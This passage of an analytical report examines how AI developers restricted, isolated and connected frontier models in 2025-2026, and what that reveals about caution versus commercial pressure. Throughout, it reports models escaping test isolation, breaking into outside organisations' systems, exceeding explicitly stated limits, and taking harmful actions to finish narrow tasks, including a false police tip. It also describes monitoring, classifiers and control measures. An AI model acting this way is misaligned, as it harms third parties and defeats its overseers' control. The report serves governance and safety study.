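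Some of OpenAI's decisions in November were cautious. When early tests showed that the new models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, the company made them refuse risky requests more often. This left them less useful than their predecessor, even for permitted security work. A company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to make a new product worse at something customers valued.

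But the release also raises doubts about how high a standard OpenAI had set in September. OpenAI found, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Poor communication about work had been one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, though the new models may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect. thezvi praised OpenAI for admitting the self-improvement rating but doubted that its controls would be enough when it mattered most.

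Anthropic had released its own new models on 9 November, Fable 5.2 for all users and Mythos 5.2 for organisations that passed its vetting. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, although Anthropic considered its safeguards equally robust. If Anthropic is right, it had learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, but otherwise it had relaxed its protections on a more capable model.

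### Restricted users, connected models

| Date | Model and rating | What the developer connected | What it restricted | How long the restriction lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent: High in biology and chemistry | Browser, code terminal, customers' data | Terminal's network use, memory, some websites | No end date at launch; OpenAI said it might revisit most of the limits |
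| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex: High in cybersecurity | Coding agent with tools | High-risk security work | OpenAI still required vetting for such work with later models |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview: no formal cybersecurity threshold | Cloud access for partners to use on their own software | All customers outside the partner programme | About two months until Fable 5, a public model of the same class |
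| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5: no formal cybersecurity threshold | Anthropic's chat, coding and work products | Risky requests, especially in cybersecurity; all use from 12 June | Suspension: 19 days. Filters: still in place on Fable 5.2 in November |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5: no formal cybersecurity threshold | Cloud access for vetted partners | All other customers | Its successor still required vetting in late November |
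| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: Critical in cybersecurity | ChatGPT and developer access, with tools | Advanced security work; at first, customers outside Daybreak | A few days planned for general access; no end date for security work |
| Late September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra: held back for its conduct | No public connection | The whole model | OpenAI released a replacement after nearly two months |
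| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: no formal cybersecurity threshold | Fable for all users, Mythos for vetted ones | Risky security and biology requests on Fable | No end date |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: Critical in cybersecurity | ChatGPT, Codex and developer access | A wider range of risky security requests | No end date |

In most of these cases, the developer limited who could use the model or what it would help with, and left the model connected. For example, OpenAI told developers that Trusted Access, its program for vetted security customers, governs who may use a model but "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". It advised customers whose agents could take sensitive actions to set their own limits on files and networks, keep records, and pause risky changes until a person approved them. The customers who receive the most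 permissive cybersecurity models are therefore responsible for much of the containment around them.

This pattern is compatible with all three hypotheses. If the main danger is criminal misuse, a careful developer has good reason to check who uses a model and what they ask for. A developer under commercial pressure would also rather block a small share of requests than remove tools or web access, since an agent without them would be worth far less to almost every customer. A developer affected by lock-in would avoid disconnecting models because its existing products depend on those connections.

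The cases test the value of a release much more than the difficulty of switching models. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, customers kept every model they already had and didn't have to rebuild anything. These decisions show that developers would sometimes give up new revenue. Only the suspension of Fable 5 took away a model customers already had, and the government forced that suspension.

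### How long developers withhold a capability

Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the general public for about two months, but it has restricted their most dangerous uses for much longer. In late November, more than seven months after Glasswing launched, only vetted organisations could use Mythos directly, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI began vetting users for high-risk security work in February and was still doing so after Astra's release in September.

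Anthropic has steadily expanded access. It started with eleven outside launch partners, had about 200 by June, and by November was inviting security teams and life scientists to apply. It also let any customer on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5.2 without vetting through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. That gives many more companies access to some of the model's capabilities, but not direct use of it.

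Publicly available models also catch up with restricted ones. In a test of finding known software flaws, Anthropic's publicly available Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards switched off, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to vetted partners, scored 78.3%. Once a public model has the same ability, only its safeguards keep the public from using that ability. Anthropic wrote in June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, but that making any model fully resistant was probably impossible.

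Anthropic therefore began drafting a shared way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Its proposal rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. The ratings could help a developer decide whether to add a filter or act more urgently. Without a common standard, a company and a government can disagree about whether a jailbreak justifies withdrawing the model, as happened with Fable 5.

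### The open-weight lag

Restrictions also lose value when people can get the same ability elsewhere. Anyone can run a copy of an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, because the developer publishes the model's weights. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the most advanced models on cybersecurity tasks.

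If a developer restricts a capability for *r* months and an open-weight model matches it after *g* months, the restriction can deny that capability to attackers for at most:

time gained = the smaller of *r* and *g*

If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Keeping the whole model from the public for two months gained at most that much time, and protection then depended on Fable 5's filters. The longer restriction on dangerous functions could gain four to seven months, but extending it for another year would add little. These dates are rough because the estimate covers only two models and one kind of task, and the gap could change.

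Even a temporary delay can be useful because it gives the partners in Glasswing time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Once an open-weight model offers the same ability, a restriction prevents less harm, and under the decision rule a careful developer would lift it just as a commercially driven one would. Relaxing the restriction much earlier, without good safeguards to replace it, would be better evidence of commercial pressure.

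### What companies say about their rivals

Developers argue that competition limits how long they can hold back. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

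Amodei's division of the steps fits the reasoning behind Anthropic's February rewrite of its safety framework, because a company can admit outside evaluators without giving rivals much advantage. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic also asked for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would also suit Anthropic if it wanted to avoid being singled out again.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took a different view three days after Amodei's essay. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model. His example gives his view some support, because Anthropic and OpenAI had also shown that a company can hold a model back without an agreement among its rivals.

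But Anthropic had a public version of its withheld model within about two months, and OpenAI had a replacement for GPT-6.1 in nearly the same time. A company can probably lose a few weeks of sales without losing its position. Amodei was concerned about the pace of the whole field, and a developer that stopped for a year while others continued could fall a generation or more behind. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's planned stock market debut and advertised that it had beaten Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, as Bloomberg noted. The timing shows how quickly a rival could use a longer delay to win customers, though it doesn't prove that competition hurried the release.

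## Isolation of models in training, testing and internal use

Developers run their models in training, safety tests and their own staff's work long before customers see them, often without the filters that a released version would have. Several of these models reached outside systems in 2026. By the end of October, OpenAI and Anthropic had cut off live internet access for much of this work, although OpenAI had allowed it in training as early as *WebGPT* in 2021.

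### Restrictions before the July incidents

Anthropic began hardening its systems in early April 2026, when its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

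Anthropic did this without being forced to by a public scandal, so it is better evidence of caution than most of what followed. But Anthropic was partly worried that well-resourced attackers would target Mythos, and any company would protect such a valuable asset. It also published this account only after the summer's incidents. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked safety tests, especially those that outside partners ran.

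OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added safeguards and then restored limited access. Staff had been using the model again for several weeks when OpenAI published this account on 20 July.

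OpenAI presented the episode as a success for gradual deployment. It argued that no test exactly matches real use, so a company should start with limited use that it can watch and stop. This works only if the company is watching the right places. The next day, OpenAI disclosed that other models had got out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

### Models that reached outside systems

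OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards to measure their full capabilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. They also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

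This incident supports Yudkowsky's old claim that a box may not contain an AI, since OpenAI had tried to isolate the models. It is weaker evidence about whether developers are willing to try. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains, however, that the company had not monitored every run in which a model used tools and had concentrated on internal use and frontier training, which it considered the riskiest work.

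The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that in six of 141,006 test runs a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful code ran on 15 real systems.

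Anthropic had told these models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the tests, so the models got online without escaping from anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, and at least twelve weeks passed before Anthropic noticed. The first two affected organisations that it reached had not noticed either.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a million runs at that rate would produce about 43 break-ins. Rates vary with the model and the test, but developers run so many tests that even very rare failures will recur.

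Anthropic then ran a much larger search of 481 million transcripts. Its 9 September report brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By the end of August, it was describing them as a failure of operational security and also as two alignment problems. Its models had interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A model willing to cause harm to finish a task is a risk on any connection, including one its developer opened on purpose, so checking settings more carefully would address only part of the problem.

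### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute had opened such a connection in a test that began on 25 July. It told AI agents to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions specified which networks the agents could attack and named several systems they had to leave alone. The institute switched on live internet access so the agents could download tools and work more like a human attacker. It also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

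In August the institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to OpenAI, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved models from another laboratory. Anthropic confirmed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions in the institute's testing. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found Mythos 5 had not escaped its sandbox and no real-world harm had resulted.

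Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. If the runs were independent, a true rate from roughly 4% to 15% would fit the result. The institute had told the agents to attack something and had removed safeguards that customers' models have, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often customers' agents misbehave. Anthropic's figure of one in 23,500 counts only break-ins at real organisations, so the two rates cannot be compared directly.

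The test is more informative about whether models respect limits. In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions wrongly stated there was no internet access and did not specify where the model could look. The institute stated its limits explicitly, but agents still exceeded them in some runs. This weakens the explanation that models cause trouble only when someone gives them false information about their surroundings.

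The institute, which also had no product to sell, connected the models because it wanted a realistic test. Connecting a dangerous model during testing is therefore not, by itself, a sign of commercial pressure. Isolation makes a test safer but can make the result less useful for predicting what the model would do outside it. After its own incidents, Anthropic asked for a broader discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

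### The training pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run and a significant amount of other work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*.

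Anthropic paused its partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed. Partners testing models with reduced safeguards now had to isolate them from the internet by default, check the isolation before every test, and monitor each run live. They could still ask for internet access if a test required it.

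Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that at the start of September both companies were slowing or pausing some work, but "neither is stopping." OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI gained internet access through a misconfiguration. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. This pause is stronger evidence of caution than the August one, because the access was brief and limited and OpenAI had already begun strengthening its controls. To keep to its schedule, OpenAI could have corrected the setting and stopped only the affected run.

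### A false police tip

The models in these incidents were mostly among the most capable of their time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was an exception. On 18 July, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. It wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect.

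The police department's system marked the message as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the crime centre. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that Anthropic found the submission only on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic thought the model had probably been producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

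Nothing here suggests that Haiku 4.5 could cause severe harm, so it is still a weak model under this report's definitions. But the case shows that a weak model can still do harm. A false witness statement could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and sending one takes no special hacking skill. The police department's spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, limited the damage in this case.

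The delay also weakens the argument that connecting models early teaches developers about failures while the stakes are low, because developers learn only from the failures they notice. If a model can send a false tip during a harmless-looking test without anyone at the company noticing for ten weeks, a clean record may be partly due to how little the company checked.

### The October decisions

Anthropic included the police tip in a report published on 9 October. The company had found models submitting real forms when they should have stopped, running commands on a university's server, and obtaining public data without paying the required fee. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and much less serious than those of the earlier incidents, but it cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until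 it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reported that the company had also abandoned some public tests or moved them offline.

The ban did not cover every setting where the problem had appeared. In one case, Mythos 5 obtained the paid data while a company researcher was using the model for work, not during an evaluation. Anthropic said it would continue to review its records of internal use and training.

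OpenAI announced on 23 October that it would train frontier models without live internet access. It gave them an "offline world" instead, a large store of saved and indexed web pages where they could practise searching, browsing and using applications. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that the model that got online on 20 September had found a way out of this offline world. This indicates that OpenAI had begun isolating its training before the announcement, within about two months of the Hugging Face disclosure.

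OpenAI kept some outside connections for measurements, logging and authentication, so this is still not the sealed computer of the early debates. OpenAI had its own models look for weaknesses, and they found flaws in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened the connections. It said complete isolation was not feasible for now because some monitoring and testing still required outside links, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

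The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. OpenAI reported that its monitors were catching every attempt by its models to get round security, but acknowledged that stronger models might find unknown weaknesses.

Some 400 scientists also called for isolation in October 2026, which few had done in the earlier debate. Both companies had introduced their first restrictions before October, so the call cannot have prompted them.

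### What isolation cost

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to InfoCom, it added in a statement reported on 1 December that pausing its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI did not quantify either burden. It also had a reason to emphasise them, since it was asking for common standards that would place similar burdens on its rivals.

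An anonymous OpenAI security engineer explained in September why isolating models was difficult. Training requires access to many different resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments. InfoCom reported the engineer's complaint that almost every post they wrote drew five to ten comments telling OpenAI to simply disconnect its models. The engineer still thought the problem was solvable, and within weeks OpenAI had announced something close to what the commenters wanted.

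Physical separation would be more burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed "air-gapping", in which a data centre has no physical connection to the internet. He said research teams would have to work inside the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere, and questioned whether the added security would justify the burden, particularly for a company acting alone. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* (2026) cited his view alongside OpenAI's decision, but OpenAI chose a form of isolation that lets researchers work remotely.

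Much of what OpenAI described was the one-off expense of rebuilding its research systems, which the earlier decision rule counts as a switching cost. Air-gapping would add a cost that continues for as long as the separation lasts. OpenAI took on the switching cost within a few months, so its reliance on connected training had not made isolation prohibitively expensive, but it has not shown that it would accept the continuing cost of an air gap.

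Some of Anthropic's models did harm because they mistook real systems for part of a simulation. Practising only on offline copies of websites might increase the chance that a model makes that mistake when it first uses the real ones. This is speculation, and developers could train models to avoid the mistake, but it is a reason to be careful about treating good behaviour offline as proof of good behaviour online.

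### What remained connected

OpenAI had not restored live internet access in frontier training by 18 November, when it again called training without it the responsible approach. Neither company appears to have announced a return to the old practice by the start of December. OpenAI had said in October that the restriction would last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that it had not said what those improvements would be. Outsiders therefore have no stated standard for judging a decision to reconnect.

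The restrictions also differed greatly between the stages of a model's life.

| Setting | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No live internet for frontier models | Outgoing traffic blocked by default; extra monitoring in higher-risk environments |
| Testing | Isolated environments; live internet unnecessary for most tests, according to OpenAI | No live internet in internal evaluations; isolation by default in partners' cybersecurity tests |
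| Use by staff | Wider internet access, with monitoring of all use involving tools | Isolation or automatic checks for the most autonomous agents; later review of most other agent use |
| Use by customers | Connected agents, with safeguards | Connected agents, with safeguards |

At OpenAI, isolation loosens abruptly between the first two rows and the third. Once a model moves into internal use, staff may give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site. OpenAI has built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast enough for many emergencies, but someone must first notice the problem.

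OpenAI said that it relies most on isolation during training because that is when it is least certain that a model is aligned. As its confidence grows, it gives the model more access and relies more on alignment and monitoring. This order is reasonable, and it is close to the one in Bostrom's story, in which researchers let a system out because it had behaved well in a sandbox. Unlike those researchers, OpenAI keeps monitoring the model after letting it out, so its plan does not depend entirely on the good behaviour being genuine.

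### Whether the reversal supports the reply

Defenders of the reply can point out that OpenAI reversed an established practice in about two months. It acted on the WebGPT team's principle that more capable models need a stronger case for web access, accepted delays, and applied the restriction to all frontier models. Its earlier willingness to connect weak models poorly predicted how it would train frontier models.

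But OpenAI acted after its models had harmed outsiders. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. In November, California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested those accusations. Even so, a company interested only in profit would have good reason to isolate its models once break-ins threatened to bring lawsuits and new laws.

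How much we can infer from the decision therefore depends heavily on its timing. Suppose a risk-sensitive developer would isolate training before any public incident with probability 0.4, and a commercially driven one with probability 0.1. Seeing a developer do so would lower the probability of commercial pressure from the 52% in the earlier example to 21%. After a public break-in, the two probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.7, and the same decision would lower it only to 46%. These numbers are illustrative, but the decision is much easier to explain once the harm is public.

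OpenAI and Anthropic also isolated their models where doing so cost the least revenue. The offline world exists partly to train agents such as OpenAI's Dots, which browse the web and use applications for customers. OpenAI could isolate this training without withdrawing any of those products. Anthropic likewise exempted customers using safeguarded models such as Fable 5 from its rules for testers.

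There is a good safety argument for the distinction. Customers' models have filters that testers deliberately remove, and Anthropic said that its ordinary safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in the July incidents. A careful developer would therefore isolate the unprotected versions first. Haiku's police tip is harder to fit into this argument, because a filter built to detect hacking would be unlikely to stop a model from filling in a public form. Anthropic later built tools that it said blocked all the cases in its October report, but it tested them on failures it already knew about.

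The record provides only limited support for lock-in. OpenAI wanted to prevent unauthorised access and knew that the remaining outside services had contained flaws, but it kept some of them because its monitoring and testing depended on them. This resembles the sign of lock-in described earlier, where a developer wants more containment than its existing systems allow. But logging and authentication may be worth connecting even in a system designed from scratch, and some of these links help staff notice when a model misbehaves. To show whether the connections remain because of lock-in or because they are useful, OpenAI would have to say which ones it would leave out if it rebuilt its research systems.

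## How far AI was built into software and work before the danger thresholds

OpenAI could decide alone to isolate its training because it owned most of the systems involved, but its customers' connections are spread across the software and working habits of many companies. The lock-in hypothesis holds only if these companies built AI into their work before developers rated their models dangerous, and if it is hard to remove. When they did so is much better documented than how hard it is to remove.

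### A standard for connecting models

In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free set of rules for connecting AI applications to other software. Anthropic wrote that even the most sophisticated models were "constrained by their isolation from data", which MCP was meant to fix. Until then, every new data source needed its own custom connection. Connecting 10 AI applications to 100 services might take 1,000 custom connections. With a shared standard it takes 110, one for each application and each service.

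The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation describes how an AI application, such as Claude Desktop, connects to "servers", programs that offer access to something like a database, a calendar or a web browser. The application gets a list of tools from each server, with each tool's name, description and required inputs, and combines these lists into one for the model. When the model requests a tool, the application intercepts the request, sends it to the right server and gives the model the result. If a server's tools change, the server can notify the application, which then updates the combined list.

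The application keeps the list of connected tools, so a company that replaces the model does not have to set up the connections again. A strong model therefore gets the connections made for a weak one by default, which is a good technical reason to expect lock-in. But the same design lets whoever runs the application remove a tool in a single place.

Anthropic's rivals adopted the standard quickly. Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol* cites news reports that OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and that Google announced its support in April. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic co-founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The fund has since announced 97 new members. Anthropic can therefore no longer withdraw the standard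 alone, though every developer still controls its own applications.

Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. By late July 2026, monthly downloads had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Claude's directory of ready-made connections grew from over 75 to over 950 in the same period. Anthropic also let a company's administrator authorise a connection once for the whole organisation, so that it already worked when employees first logged in.

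### Agents that act

Several products that could act for customers also came out before the first danger ratings. In October 2024, Anthropic offered developers a model that could operate a computer. OpenAI released its browsing agent, Operator, in January 2025. A month later, Anthropic previewed Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands on a user's machine.

Outside programmers sometimes connected AI models to other software before the models' developers did. Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?* that someone published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI did so that August. Even if a developer had waited, customers could have connected its models to their calendars by installing the unofficial server.

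Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers and sorted them by what they let an agent do. Some only read data, some only help with reasoning, and "action" tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, which made up 14% of the tools but 45% of use.

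Stein measured use by downloads, which were available for only 3,854 of the servers. A download doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool, and many downloads probably came from programmers testing new tools. About 90% of the downloads were for software work, so the study shows little about hospitals or banks. However, the shift towards action is so large that it would remain even if the measurements were considerably wrong, and it took only 15 months. *WebGPT*'s designers had relied on their model being able only to read.

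### What users let agents do

Coding agents usually ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this a deliberately conservative default. The default protects users only if they read the requests, and several studies from 2026 suggest that many don't.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reported that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times automatically approved all its actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic took this to mean that experienced users still supervised the agent, but in a different way. This is plausible, but people can interrupt only after the agent has started, which may be too late if it has already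 deleted something.

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its developer service. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and could not see everything its customers had built around the model.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate might be reasonable. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more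 requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer with a real database to lose. But other research suggests a similar pattern. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

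*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who used coding agents in August and September. About 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was lowest for letting agents read passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for giving them access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%).

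Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make people more careful. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard about and how many actions they approved. The respondents volunteered and described their own behaviour, so the percentages may not apply to programmers in general. Even so, an AI developer probably can't rely on warnings to make its customers contain a dangerous model.

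Anthropic responded by making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or risky. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its testers. Willison agreed that this was better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but pointed out that the other 11% would still get through.

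The timing makes Anthropic's motives hard to explain simply. Anthropic announced the change eight days after reporting that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. In late October, two weeks after cutting off live internet access for its internal evaluations, it said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. It was isolating its own tests while letting customers' agents work for longer without a person. If Anthropic's figures are right, the classifier is safer than having users click to approve actions, so a careful developer could have made the same choice. Auto mode also suited Anthropic commercially, and the company advertised that business customers who used it completed about 25% more code changes.

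### Dependence on agents at work

Surveys suggest that AI agents spread quickly among programmers. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which 31% said they used agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, the figure was 59%. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of people, but that alone is unlikely to explain a near doubling in about a year.

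Agents also came to write much of the software that connects other agents. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the method detected only assistance that programmers left visible in their records. As agents make connections cheaper to build, a firm can integrate more of its systems without hiring anyone. Agents may also make connections cheaper to replace, which would reduce lock-in.

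Some firms have reorganized regular work around agents. An Adobe team uses them to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. The self-driving technology company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning. The health company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. At Honeycomb, whose software helps engineers monitor their systems, agents make nearly 20% of all interactive queries each month, according to a statement the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with its July release. Anthropic and the project chose these examples to promote their products, so they show what is possible more than what is typical.

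Anthropic's own staff also left more of their work to AI. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If staff stepped in less often because the agent worked better, they had good reason to rely on it, but that reliance would still make the agent harder to restrict later.

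### Integration and the danger ratings

| Date | Integration | Ratings and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2023 | Bing's assistant and ChatGPT plugins | None |
| October 2024–February 2025 | First computer-use, browsing and coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI; MCP | None |
| March–April 2025 | OpenAI and Google support MCP | OpenAI says it is close to systems with a meaningful risk of severe harm |
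| May–July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Anthropic's precautionary protections for Claude Opus 4; OpenAI's first High rating, in biology and chemistry |
| December 2025 | Over 97 million MCP downloads a month | |
| February 2026 | Action tools reach 65% of use; experienced users approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions | OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity |
| July 2026 | Over 400 million MCP downloads a month | |
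| August–September 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code | OpenAI's first Critical rating, in cybersecurity |

Whether integration came before the danger thresholds depends on the threshold. The standard and the first agent products came before any of the ratings, but most of the measured change in habits and dependence came between the first High rating and the first Critical one.

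The High rating in cybersecurity, from February 2026, is probably the fairest threshold to use, because disconnection matters much more for a model that can carry out cyberattacks than for one with the biology and chemistry rating of July 2025. The first Critical rating, in September 2026, came after developers had had months of warning.

In February 2026 AI integration was already substantial but still growing fast. Anthropic said that monthly MCP downloads had quadrupled during 2026 to 400 million in late July. If growth was steady, monthly downloads were about 126 million when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, and roughly two-thirds of July's volume was added after the rating. Downloads are only a rough guide to integration, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly.

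Lock-in might help explain why OpenAI left GPT-5.3-Codex connected, since customers had already built much around connected models, but it can't explain why developers then made connecting easier. In 2026, Anthropic expanded its directory and introduced one-step authorisation for whole companies while it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic trusted its safeguards, wanted the business, or quite possibly both, but earlier commitments didn't force it to add new connections.

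### Changing models and disconnecting them

Most research on switching costs in AI is about moving between providers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that customers cannot easily transfer their chat history when they switch. It also cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many companies' models. Closed models handled about 80% of the text there between May and September 2025, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models.

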